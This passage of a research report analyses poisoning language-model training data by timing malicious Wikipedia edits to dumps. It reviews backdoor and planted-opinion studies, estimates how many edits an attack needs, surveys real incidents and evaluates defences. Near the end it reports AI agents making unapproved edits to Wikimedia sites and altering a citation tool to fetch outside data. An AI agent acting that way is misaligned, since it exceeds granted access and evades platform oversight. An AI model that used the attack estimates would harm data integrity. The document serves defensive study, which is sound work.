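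To test the effect of order, the researchers gave the same poisoned text to versions of the model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and near the end. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, where a batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Each batch had 1,024 texts, all of them poisoned, so this took about 4,100 poisoned texts.

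That is far more than 250, but density, the number of poisoned texts in each batch, explains at least some of the difference. When the researchers increased it, the attack needed more poisoned texts in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that training has to adjust the model a certain number of times, however many poisoned texts contribute to each adjustment. A few hundred documents scattered across a huge corpus would rarely share a batch, so density probably matters little for a realistic attack.

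The order of the training data could still matter, because the backdoor slowly weakened when pretraining continued on clean text only. A poisoned article near the start of training may therefore have less effect than one near the end.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. For one model, they fitted this formula to the success rate *S*:

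*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

where *n* is the number of examples in the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The "near-constant" number in the title therefore does grow, but extremely slowly. Other formulas might fit the results about as well, and this one says nothing about pretraining.

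Clean text can strengthen a backdoor, at least in fine-tuning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared, but it never did. After they added 100,000 similar but clean examples without the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name. Their explanation is that the clean examples help the model learn what sets the poisoned ones apart. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and it still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

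A poisoned Wikipedia article would be among millions of similar clean ones, so the same thing could conceivably happen in pretraining, though Clarke and colleagues did not test this.

### More complicated behaviours

The figure of 250 documents comes only from experiments that trained models to produce gibberish, one of the simplest behaviours to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder behaviour, issuing a harmful command when a trigger was present. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then turned them into agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands.

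When poisoned text made up 0.1% of tokens, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The largest model issued it in 50.9% of single attempts. With the other kind of trigger, the largest model's figure over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

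With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% at all three sizes. This isn't quite a fair comparison with Souly and colleagues' result, because these documents were much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens each, for a total of around 50,000. But even with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the success rate over 32 attempts was only 1.4% in one run of the largest model and 0.1% or less for the smaller ones. These low-rate results come from single runs and are noisy, but they suggest that a more complicated behaviour takes much more poisoned text.

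The studies also disagree about how well post-training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their main models, but they trained a poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, which almost eliminated its language-switching backdoor. That training targeted the behaviour they had planted, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could not do. Hu and colleagues used general post-training instead, and for their largest model and stronger trigger, the backdoor's success rate hardly changed between the first stage (92.0%) and the last (92.7%).

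### From web comments to a trained model

Graf and colleagues studied both whether planted text gets into a corpus and what it does to a model. Their estimate of 0.13% for reader comments is the product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

The first probability comes from a sample of 181,857 crawled pages. The last combines the pass rates of three filters. General rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left.

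Any of the three stages can block a route completely. Graf and colleagues also considered online advertisements, which let outsiders put text on other people's pages. They found more than a million advertising slots in the crawl data but no text advertisements, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. The second probability is therefore practically zero for this route.

The calculation for comments has no term for moderators who delete them, whereas the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia takes removal by editors into account.

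Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two-thirds of planted claims survived this rewriting, but gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the documents. In a third set of documents, the trigger survived in 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the text that creates the gibberish backdoor.

Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned text could change a model's opinions about brands. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, and added short questions and answers that favoured one of two competing companies. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model, trained without the added text, does this about half the time. The table shows the increase over a clean model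 of the same size, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

| Poison rate (tokens) | 65 million, before | 65 million, after | 1.3 billion, before | 1.3 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the largest model favoured the planted company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.3 points, which could well be noise, since the test had only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies. Using a hundred times as much poisoned text barely changed the result after fine-tuning.

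Fine-tuning also removed a larger share of the effect in the bigger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that bigger models kept their backdoor better. Perhaps ordinary conversations weaken a general preference but leave a backdoor intact because they never contain the trigger. That wouldn't explain why Zhang and colleagues' slanted comparisons survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their study used different training recipes and many more topics. The evidence on planted opinions is mixed.

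The format of the poisoned text may matter too. Many of the experiments used imitation chat transcripts, which would look odd in an encyclopedia. When Graf and colleagues removed the chat labels, the effect on the largest model was about as strong as with them before fine-tuning, but disappeared afterwards. But Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose worked better than transcripts for their backdoor. An attacker limited to encyclopedic prose may therefore be at a disadvantage for some behaviours but not others.

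### From 250 documents to 3,850 edits

Graf and colleagues estimate the number of attempts an attacker needs by dividing the number of poisoned documents, *n*, by the chance *p* that one attempt succeeds. The same formula works for frontrunning poisoning. If an attacker needs 250 captured edits and each well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance,

attempts ≈ *n* / *p* = 250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850.

For a mixture like Olmo 3's, which left out more than a third of the encyclopedia documents, the number would rise to about 6,000.

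Nearly 4,000 malicious edits would be very hard to hide on Wikipedia. The 2022 dump took less than a day, so the attacker would have to make an edit at least every 22 seconds on average. Spreading the edits over several months wouldn't help much, because a developer who trains on a single snapshot gets only the malicious edits that snapshot captured.

The attacker could use many accounts to get around the limits on each. But a backdoor needs the same trigger in all the poisoned documents, so an editor who noticed it in one article could search for it in the others, and a filter could then block new edits that contained it. Even without a shared trigger, an editor who finds one bad edit may find others, as happened with Magnus's false statements about philosophers.

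The 6.5% success rate comes from ordinary edits that editors mostly found one at a time, and it assumes that catching one bad edit doesn't make the others easier to find. The rate would probably fall during the attack, because catching one of the attacker's edits could lead editors to the rest. Gibberish would succeed even less often than the average edit, since bots revert that kind of vandalism within seconds.

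Better-disguised edits would be more likely to end up in the snapshot. If 17% were captured, as Magnus's survival rates suggest, an attacker would need about 1,500 attempts to get 250 edits in, or roughly one a minute for a whole day. That many edits would still be conspicuous, and gibberish can't be disguised the way Magnus's plausible claims about philosophers were.

By the same formula, an attacker would need to post on about 6,300 pages that have comments to produce 250 poisoned documents, which is close to the figure for Wikipedia and the Olmo 3 mixture. Including the 96.6% of pages that have no comments raises the number to about 190,000. The main difference is in who might notice, because comments can be spread over thousands of unrelated websites with separate moderators, while all edits to English Wikipedia appear in one public feed that volunteers and bots watch all day.

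### Whether repeated passes count as more documents

Developers have often trained models on Wikipedia several times, and GPT-3's training included 3.4 passes over it. If a second pass over a poisoned article had the same effect as a second poisoned article, those passes would have reduced the number of captured edits needed from 250 to about 74, and the number of attempts to about 1,130. None of the poisoning studies tested this, but experiments on how models learn facts offer some evidence.

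*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes inserting new facts into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each exposure to a fact made the model a little more likely to produce it, but part of that gain then faded. Identical repeats had a larger effect at first than paraphrases, but their effect faded faster, and by the end the two were about equally effective. This suggests that repeating a passage has about as much effect as adding a new one with the same content.

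According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved for up to about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With paraphrases, it improved for up to about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Most of the documented mixtures repeat Wikipedia fewer than four times, well below both thresholds.

However, a few repeats may have little effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk put test questions with their correct answers into the training data to see how much this would inflate the model's scores. Questions that appeared four times raised the score by about one percentage point, and those that appeared 144 times raised it by 19. The model had forgotten much of what it learned from these questions by the end of training.

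Training a model on a passage once may not teach it anything. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) compares passages inserted once with passages inserted in ten different wordings. The single insertions had less effect throughout, and in models near the end of pretraining they made the new fact slightly less likely than before. So one false sentence in one article would probably have little effect, particularly in a mixture like Olmo 3's, which includes only about 0.7 passes over Wikipedia.

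Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. The poisoning rate of 0.001% allowed about 520,000 poisoned tokens in the largest model's corpus. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the model was trained on each one about 260 times. The 11.2-point shift therefore came from far more repetition than a captured Wikipedia edit would normally get.

### Short edits inside long articles

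The calculation of 3,850 attempts counts each captured edit as a whole poisoned document. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about three times the length of an average encyclopedia document in Dolma 3. Few Wikipedia edits add that much text, and one that did would attract attention.

Their Pythia experiments more closely resemble an edited article. In these, they took ordinary texts of 2,048 tokens, inserted the trigger and changed only the next 300 tokens. The model still learned the backdoor, although about 85% of each text was clean. But 300 tokens is still a long passage, about ten times the length of a typical sentence.

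If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attack becomes much harder. Reaching 420,000 tokens would take 14,000 captured sentences of 30 tokens each, or about 215,000 attempts at a success rate of 6.5%.

The experiments don't settle whether 3,850 or 215,000 is closer to the right figure. Hu and colleagues' results with short documents suggest that length may matter, but their backdoor was also more complicated, so the effects of length and complexity are hard to separate. None of these studies tested length directly by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed and varying the length of the planted passage.

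## Cases of real edits that reached AI systems

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone timing an edit to get it into a Wikipedia snapshot. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because nobody seems to have published a systematic search for such edits.

### Searching for past attacks

Carlini and colleagues searched only for past uses of their other attack, split-view poisoning. They looked for web domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset listed them. In a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, one domain matched, and its new owner was just showing advertisements. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to an image file, added two domains, but neither had really changed hands.

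The search was harder in LAION-400M, where about 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one altered picture within months of the dataset's release. The researchers checked a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious, but they could easily have missed a small attack among so many innocent changes.

A search for frontrunning would run into the same problem. The obvious sign is an edit that entered a snapshot and that editors reverted soon afterwards, but ordinary vandalism leaves the same trace. A more suspicious pattern would be one account repeatedly editing different articles shortly before the dump copied each of them, though an attacker could avoid this by using a new account for every edit.

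### Vandalism captured by accident

Vandals who don't know about dumps must also get some edits into snapshots by chance. No one seems to have published a count of these edits in the snapshots or in the datasets that developers make from them.

The available figures measure the share of edits that are vandalism. Poynter (2018) reports Wikimedia's estimate of about 2.5% of daily edits. The *PAN Wikipedia Vandalism Corpus 2010 (PAN-WVC-10)* (2010), a collection for testing vandalism-detection software, has 2,391 cases among 32,452 edits, or 7.4%.

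These shares give a rough idea of how much vandalism a snapshot would capture:

vandalised articles in a snapshot ≈ vandalism edits per day × average number of days each one lasts.

Suppose, for illustration, that an edition receives 100,000 edits a day and 2.5% of them, or 2,500, are vandalism. If each lasted 2.5 hours, the average revert delay in the 2023 study, a snapshot would include about 260 of them. If 7.4% of edits were vandalism, it would include about 770. In an encyclopedia of 7 million articles, either number is equivalent to around 0.01% of articles or less.

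The true number could be far higher, because the average delay leaves out vandalism that nobody ever reverts. In The Signpost's sample of 100 articles, two still contained vandalism. At that rate, about 140,000 articles in today's English Wikipedia would contain vandalism, though two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Unnoticed vandalism may therefore make up most of the vandalism in snapshots.

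Developers rarely screen out vandalism when they choose articles. According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every page in the main namespace, which holds the articles, regardless of quality. Scattered vandalism probably does little to a model, since each case has different wording and the training experiments needed many texts with the same purpose. But it would make an edit meant to poison a model harder to spot.

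### Voice assistants that repeated vandalism

The closest known parallel to a captured edit involves Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In June 2019, someone edited Wikipedia's article on the cardiac cycle, adding a passage that called the heartbeat harmful and urged readers to kill themselves. Editors removed it within hours. That December, British tabloids reported that Alexa had read the passage aloud to a woman who asked about the cardiac cycle. The Washington Times (2019) found identical wording in the Wikipedia article's public edit history.

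In a short statement, Amazon told the newspaper that it had fixed the error but did not explain where Alexa got the text. If the woman heard it shortly before the reports, the text had been gone from the live article for about six months, so Alexa was presumably reading from an old copy, either Amazon's own or one on another website.

This case supports one part of the argument for frontrunning poisoning, that a copy can preserve a sentence long after editors delete it, but there is no sign that the vandal timed the edit. Alexa also seems to have recited stored text, so the case doesn't show that a model learned anything from the edit in training.

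On Thanksgiving in 2018, Apple's Siri showed a picture of a penis to users who asked about Donald Trump, apparently because somebody had put it in his Wikipedia article, according to The Independent's *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image*. In iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*, a Wikipedia administrator says that for around two hours, three accounts kept adding the image and other editors kept removing it. Siri's answers switched back and forth as the article changed.

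KHOU reported that Apple stopped showing images for these questions the same day and had fixed the problem by the next morning. Wikipedia blocked the three accounts and locked the article so that only administrators could edit it.

Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) use the Siri case in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* to argue that attacks on Wikipedia already reach systems that answer questions. Search engines answer from an index, a stored and organised copy of the web. If a page contains a false statement when the engine indexes it, the statement stays in the index until the engine indexes the page again. A Wikipedia snapshot likewise keeps any false statement that was on a page when it was copied.

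The Alexa case is the better example of snapshot poisoning, because Alexa still used the text after it was removed from Wikipedia. Siri is a poor example because it seems to have followed the live article almost immediately.

A system that looks up its answers is also much easier to mislead than one that must learn the falsehood in pretraining. Weller and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Wikipedia by replacing the correct answer throughout an article with a wrong one of the same type, such as one city with another. After they altered one article per question, one system correctly answered only about half of the questions it had previously gotten right.

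People discovered these cases partly because users received the vandals' exact text or picture, which anyone could match against Wikipedia's edit history. Weller and colleagues note that attacks through Wikipedia are the easiest to trace, and that other websites keep much less of a record. A language model that had learned a false claim from a snapshot might express it in new words, with nothing to connect it to a particular edit.

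### The Pro-Animal Wikipedians

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who, without breaking any rules, add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. In June 2026, Brazilek and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of real edits and language models, covering 125 of the group's edits to 115 pages. They concluded that the edits measurably influence how language models handle animal welfare.

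The researchers first used a method called TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar calculates how training on a text would adjust the model's parameters and does the same for a question. It then ranks the texts by how closely the two adjustments match. The researchers gave it 36 animal-welfare sections and 36 other sections from the same articles, so a random ranking would fill about half of the top places with animal-welfare sections.

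For 80 questions about animal welfare, the animal-welfare sections filled 68.0% of the top five places. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they filled 51.7%, about what would be expected by chance.

This doesn't show that the edits influenced Llama. TrackStar ranked only the 72 sections that the researchers supplied and did not search Meta's training data. Sections on animal welfare would probably match questions on animal welfare whoever wrote them, even if the model had never been trained on them.

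The second method, MAGIC, works backwards through a training run to estimate how much worse the model would predict a text if one document had been missing. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 documents, half of them sections from the campaign and half random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They repeated the fine-tuning with five different orderings of the documents for each set of questions.

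For the animal-welfare questions, all ten of the most influential documents came from the campaign in every ordering. For the other questions, four to six of the ten did, close to the five expected by chance. The campaign's documents had slightly more influence on average for these other questions, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five orderings. The study's claim of "no effect" on unrelated questions is therefore a little too strong.

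The most influential edits tended to give concrete details, such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's criticism of the chain's slow progress. Short statements of a politician's views had much less influence.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on the campaign's sections and another on the random passages, then compared the copies by perplexity, where lower is better.

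| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the campaign's sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model became better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on. The abstract describes the animal-welfare test text as "held-out", meaning the model had not trained on it, but the methods section describes testing both models on the two sets used for training. If the methods section is correct, the models may have memorised part of the text, and almost any passages would have given a similar result.

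Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how well models predict text and did not test what a chatbot would tell a user. They suggest that later work compare the campaign's edits with animal-welfare text by other writers, since their own design can't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of the subject matter. The researchers also have a stake in the result, since one of them belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians and they disclose affiliations with animal-welfare research organisations.

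They nevertheless argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in such a model than in their experiments, largely because developers repeat Wikipedia in training. But this estimate compares pretraining a large model with pretraining a small one, whereas they measured influence in fine-tuning, where the campaign supplied half of the documents. In the Dolma 3 pool, the campaign's 118 documents would be about one in 84 million. The number of documents may matter more than their share, as it did in the backdoor experiments, but a fine-tuning run on 236 documents is still very weak evidence about pretraining.

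They also point out that news reports and press releases contain many of the same facts. A large model is therefore more likely to have learned those facts, but the Wikipedia edits are less likely to be the reason.

Timing played no part in this campaign. The edits followed Wikipedia's policies and survived its normal review, so they could enter one snapshot after another without anyone predicting when the snapshots would be taken. Frontrunning poisoning is useful mainly for text that editors would soon remove, so a group that can write edits other editors will accept has little reason to use it.

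### Unapproved edits by AI agents

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. The edits were on pages general readers do not normally see, as a longer quotation in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) shows, although Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describes them as unpublished. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, which are for practising edits.

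A few others changed the settings of a citation tool. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the foundation believes the agents wanted to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. They also tried and failed to use a public note-taking service for this. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

None of this looks like an attempt to poison training data. Sandbox pages are normally outside the main namespace, so most training datasets would leave them out anyway.

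The incident shows that agents can edit Wikimedia's sites without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. The foundation found the edits only because it investigated after reports of similar behaviour elsewhere, and it said that tracing the edits to an operator took considerable effort. It also warned that agents might "make misleading edits at scale".

That could matter for frontrunning poisoning, because an attack with thousands of edits would be far less work for software than for a person. But sandbox tests reveal little about whether agents could get false statements past the volunteers who patrol articles. Those volunteers do catch some automated editors. In another 2026 case, Gizmodo reported that Wikipedia had banned an AI agent, whose operator called the ban an "overreaction".

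## Defences and how far they have been tested

Volunteers will not catch every bad edit before it enters a dump. But frontrunning poisoning also works only if the attacker can predict when a page will be copied and nobody corrects the snapshot afterwards. Wikimedia could make the copying time unpredictable, or apply later reverts before it publishes the snapshot. Developers could also check the edit history when they build a corpus.

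Nobody seems to have tested any of these defences on planted edits, or trained a model to see whether they help. Most of the evidence is calculated from how long ordinary edits last.

### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikimedia copy articles in random order instead of by page ID. An attacker could then no longer predict when during the run Wikimedia would copy a given article.

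Suppose the dump lasts *L* hours and is equally likely to copy a given article at any moment. An edit that lasts Δ hours enters the snapshot only if the copy falls within those Δ hours, which has a chance of Δ/*L*. The chance that the edit stays out is therefore

share protected = 1 − Δ/*L*.

With the study's average delay of 2.5 hours and a dump that takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected is 1 − 2.5/24, or just under 90%. Carlini and colleagues report 89.5%. A slower dump would protect more articles, for example 96.5% if it took three days.

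The remaining 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% that the study gives for the attack with no defence, but only the 6.5% includes a strict allowance for uncertain copying times. The study therefore has no like-for-like comparison of the attack with and without random order, and the higher figure doesn't show that random order helps the attacker.

The formula also uses an average delay, which doesn't show how much the risk varies between edits. In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes ten edits just as the dump starts. Nine last five minutes and the tenth lasts a day, so the average is about 2.5 hours, as in the study. Each short edit has about a 0.3% chance of entering the snapshot, while the long one is certain to. The overall rate is still about 10%, but nearly all of it comes from the long edit, which random order does nothing to stop.

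Using the average can also understate the protection. If the tenth edit lasted ten days, the average would rise to about 24 hours and the formula would show no protection, although the nine short edits would be as unlikely to succeed as before.

A better calculation uses the whole spread of revert delays. If pages are dumped in random order, the chance that an edit made at the start of the dump will be captured is the share of edits not yet reverted at each moment, averaged over the 24 hours. Based on the study's delays, random order would let in between 11% and 33% of such edits. It would work much less well against falsehoods like Magnus's, letting in at least 59% of them.

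All of this assumes that nobody puts the text back after a revert. Carlini and colleagues warn that the protection would be weaker against an attacker who uses several accounts to restore the text automatically, since it would then be on the page for more of the day.

Random order would also complicate the old dump system, which can reuse text from the previous dump only if pages are in ID order. Because the first pass determines which revisions are included, engineers could perhaps shuffle that pass alone and sort the list by ID before the text step. If the new exports have a single cut-off, Wikimedia could instead pick that time at random from a 24-hour window. The same formula would apply to each edit, but all the edits live at that moment would enter the export together.

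### Holding the snapshot for a day

Carlini and colleagues consider their other proposal more comprehensive. Wikimedia would select each article's revision as it does now but wait some time before releasing the snapshot. During that time, only reverts and corrections by trusted editors would be added to it.

Suppose the dump copies the article with the green door at 14:00 and a trusted editor reverts the change at 14:02. An ordinary snapshot keeps the green door. With a one-day hold, the software detects the revert and uses the earlier text. Copying the article a day later would not have the same effect, because the attacker could make the edit a day later too. The software has to ignore edits by untrusted editors during the hold, because an attacker could otherwise use the extra time to revert good edits.

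Given the study's revert delays, extending review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many uncaught.

That comparison assumes an attacker who edits five minutes before the copy, but the researchers measured a timing error of about an hour. About 32% of edits last an hour, so the reduction is closer to threefold for an attacker with that error. As a rough estimate, this reduction would lower the reachable share from 6.5% to about 2%. An attacker would then need around 12,000 attempts, instead of 3,850, to have 250 edits captured.

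A one-day hold would catch fewer disguised edits. Of Magnus's false statements that lasted an hour, it would have removed less than a third.

Repeated edits are less of a problem for this defence than for random ordering, because the snapshot leaves out text that the attacker restores after the copy is made but still includes the trusted editor's revert. Both defences, however, need someone to recognise the edit as bad. Carlini and colleagues note that this may fail if an attacker makes gradual changes that look valid to people but affect what a model learns.

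Wikimedia staff had considered a similar idea more than two years before the study appeared. In September 2020, *Okapi* (RBrounley_WMF, 2020) proposed publishing five exports of each wiki, ranging from the raw text to a "safest" version. Staff on the Okapi project, which became Wikimedia Enterprise, had found that large companies sometimes picked up vandalism before editors could remove it.

In the four filtered exports, a new edit would have to stay live for a set time before it replaced the old text. The wait would depend on an automatic risk score and on whether the editor had an account. In the least strict export, an edit scored as low-risk would wait five minutes, and an edit by an unregistered user would wait up to half an hour. In the strictest, these waits would be six hours and one day. Unregistered users could also earn trust by making enough edits.

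Wikimedia's own researchers objected that nobody had evaluated the rules. One wrote that six hours for every project "is most likely wrong", since the right delay would depend on factors such as how many people read and watch a page. Others pointed out that people could make harmless edits just to reach the required number, and that several people may share one IP address. They also noted that the scores worked well for spotting spam and slurs but could not show whether a vaccine's release date was correct.

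The researchers preferred to publish the underlying signals and let each user set their own rules. The task is now closed, and its record does not show that Wikimedia released the five exports.

### Choosing revisions from the edit history

A developer can get much of the same protection without any change at Wikimedia. The edit history is public, so the developer can look up what happened to each revision and choose which one to train on. This is revision-history filtering. A simple version uses a waiting period of *N* days:

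1. Start with the newest revision of the article.
2. If the revision is less than *N* days old, step back to the one before it.
3. If an editor reverted it within *N* days, step back as well.
4. Otherwise, use this revision.
5. If no revision passes, leave the article out.

Ordinary later edits don't disqualify a revision. If the rule required a page to stay unchanged for *N* days, a busy article might never pass.

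The table shows an invented history of the article on the town with the green door.

| Revision | Saved | Change | Revert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Adds a section on the railway | None |
| 2 | 12 June, 09:00 | Puts the town's founding in the wrong century | Revision 4, three days later |
| 3 | 13 June | Corrects a comma | Revision 4, along with revision 2 |
| 4 | 15 June | Restores the text of revision 1 | None |
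| 5 | 19 June | Updates the population | None |
| 6 | 28 June | Adds the green door | None yet |

An ordinary snapshot on 30 June would contain revision 6. With a seven-day waiting period, the snapshot would instead contain revision 5, which is 11 days old, because revision 6 is only two days old. If an editor removes the mention of the door on 1 July, it never enters the corpus. If the mention stays, the corpus will lack one true detail until the developer next updates it.

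On 20 June, the same rule would have selected revision 1, because revisions 4 and 5 were too new and an editor had reverted revisions 2 and 3. The corpus would have lacked the new population figure and the corrected comma.

A waiting period that is too short lets errors through. With a wait of two days instead of seven, a developer who ran the rule at noon on 14 June would have got revision 2, which gives the wrong century, because the revert came a day later.

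Timing an edit to a snapshot gives an attacker no advantage against this rule, because the edit must last *N* days no matter when the attacker makes it. Even without timing, an edit that can last a week has about a one in four chance of entering a monthly snapshot.

Developers who use an old snapshot can check it against later edits without giving up any freshness. The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, and Ettinger and colleagues published Olmo 3 in 2025, when at least a year and a half of later edits were public. They could have checked whether editors soon reverted any of the captured revisions, and replaced only the reverted ones. This check requires the number of each captured revision, which corpus builders often discard.

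No one appears to have published a training corpus with Wikipedia revisions chosen this way, or to have measured how much poisoned text the rule would remove.

### How long to wait and where to find reverts

The best waiting period depends on how quickly editors revert. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, xcollazo (2026) analysed about 467 million reverted revisions from all Wikimedia wikis to help choose an internal table's look-back period for reverts.

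| Time since the edit | Share of reverts made by then |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These reverts are much slower than those in the 2023 study, but the figures are not comparable. The newer figures include Wikimedia's dictionaries, and on some of those more than 99% of reverts came in a later month than the edit, which looks more like bulk maintenance than patrolling. The analysis also counts any edit that exactly restores an earlier text as a revert, whatever the reason.

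Waiting slightly longer seems to gain little. Extending the wait from two days to seven catches only about 7% more of the reverts, and extending it from seven to thirty catches another 8%. A developer would need to estimate these numbers for each language edition, preferably for malicious edits alone.

Developers can use existing data and tools to identify reverts. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* describes MediaWiki History, a free dataset that records every revision since 2001 and marks which ones were reverted and which ones reverted others. Wikimedia releases a complete new version each month. Developers can also use wikiq, an open tool from communitydata.science (2026), to turn a dump of full page histories into a table with one row per revision.

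According to Wikimedia Phabricator, MediaWiki History identifies reverts in two ways. It uses a tag that Wikipedia's software puts on reverted edits, and it compares checksums, which are short codes calculated from the text of each revision. If a new revision has the same checksum as an older one, somebody has restored the older text, and the revisions in between count as reverted.

Comparing checksums works well only with the full history of the page. xcollazo's test found that 8,931 of about 174,000 edits to English Wikipedia on 15 March 2026 restored an earlier text. A search limited to the previous 48 hours found only 3,491, because even when an editor removes vandalism after one minute, the version they restore may be years old.

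The flags also contain errors. Moving or protecting a page creates a new revision with unchanged text, which the dataset can wrongly count as a revert, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake*. A missing checksum also made three months of edits to one English article appear reverted. Errors like these would make the filter choose an older revision than necessary, so the text would be out of date but not poisoned. The analyst who found them suggested relying on the tags for recent edits.

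Missed reverts are more dangerous. Suppose the editor in the invented history had corrected the century by hand on 15 June but kept the new comma. The result would match no earlier revision, and the software might not add a tag, so the filter would treat revision 2 as sound. The filter would normally choose a newer, corrected revision, but it could pick revision 2 or 3 if every later one was still too new. To avoid this, a developer could follow individual sentences through the history and keep only those that last.

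The rule is weakest on quiet pages, where a week without a revert may only mean that nobody looked. A subtle falsehood will pass if readers believe it, however long the waiting period is. An attacker with several accounts could also force the filter back to older text by repeatedly reverting good edits, though this would draw attention to the page.

### Automatic scores and review before publication

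Wikimedia's model that scores how likely an edit is to be reverted could help screen recent edits, which editors may not have had time to check. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that customers receive this score with each revision and can use it to decide whether to accept the new text or wait for the next revision. They can also see whether a new article is still hidden from search engines. Wikipedia hides new articles from search engines for 90 days unless a patroller approves them sooner.

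The model's accuracy differs greatly between languages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for edits from August 2024 to September 2025. For each edition, the team set the threshold so that the model would flag about 15% of the edits that nobody reverted.

| Wikipedia edition | Reverted edits flagged | Share of flagged edits that editors reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 97% | 23% |
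| German | 80% | 18% |
| Japanese | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 30% | 14% |

Editors had not reverted at least three-quarters of the flagged edits in each of these editions. That would be a serious problem for a bot that reverts edits automatically, but a developer who uses the previous revision instead loses only a small update. On German Wikipedia, filtering with the model would have excluded about 487,000 unreverted edits from a corpus, at least until they were old enough to trust, along with about 108,000 reverted ones.

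These results come from ordinary edits. An attacker who writes a plausible sentence may get a low score, and could test the wording beforehand if the model is publicly available. Graf and colleagues make the same assumption about the filters developers use on web pages.

Wikimedia Enterprise also supplies information about the editor, such as the number of past edits, and any protection on the page. In its sample record, an editor with 1,632 edits was only trying to simplify a table cell in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, but the model's estimated chance of a revert was 72%. Enterprise cautions that a single revision is weak evidence of trustworthiness, even if it comes from the most trusted editor, and that an edit becomes more trustworthy only after several further revisions.

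Wikimedia Enterprise's *Some of the content that came through the Realtime feed was vandalized* recommends that customers who have already shown vandalised text on their websites fetch the article again. This fixes a web page in seconds but does not change a model that has already trained on the text.

For language editions that review edits before publication, a developer could train on each article's newest approved revision instead of the newest one in the dump. That text could be badly out of date where edits wait months for review, and a reviewer may still approve a convincing falsehood.

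### Comparing successive snapshots

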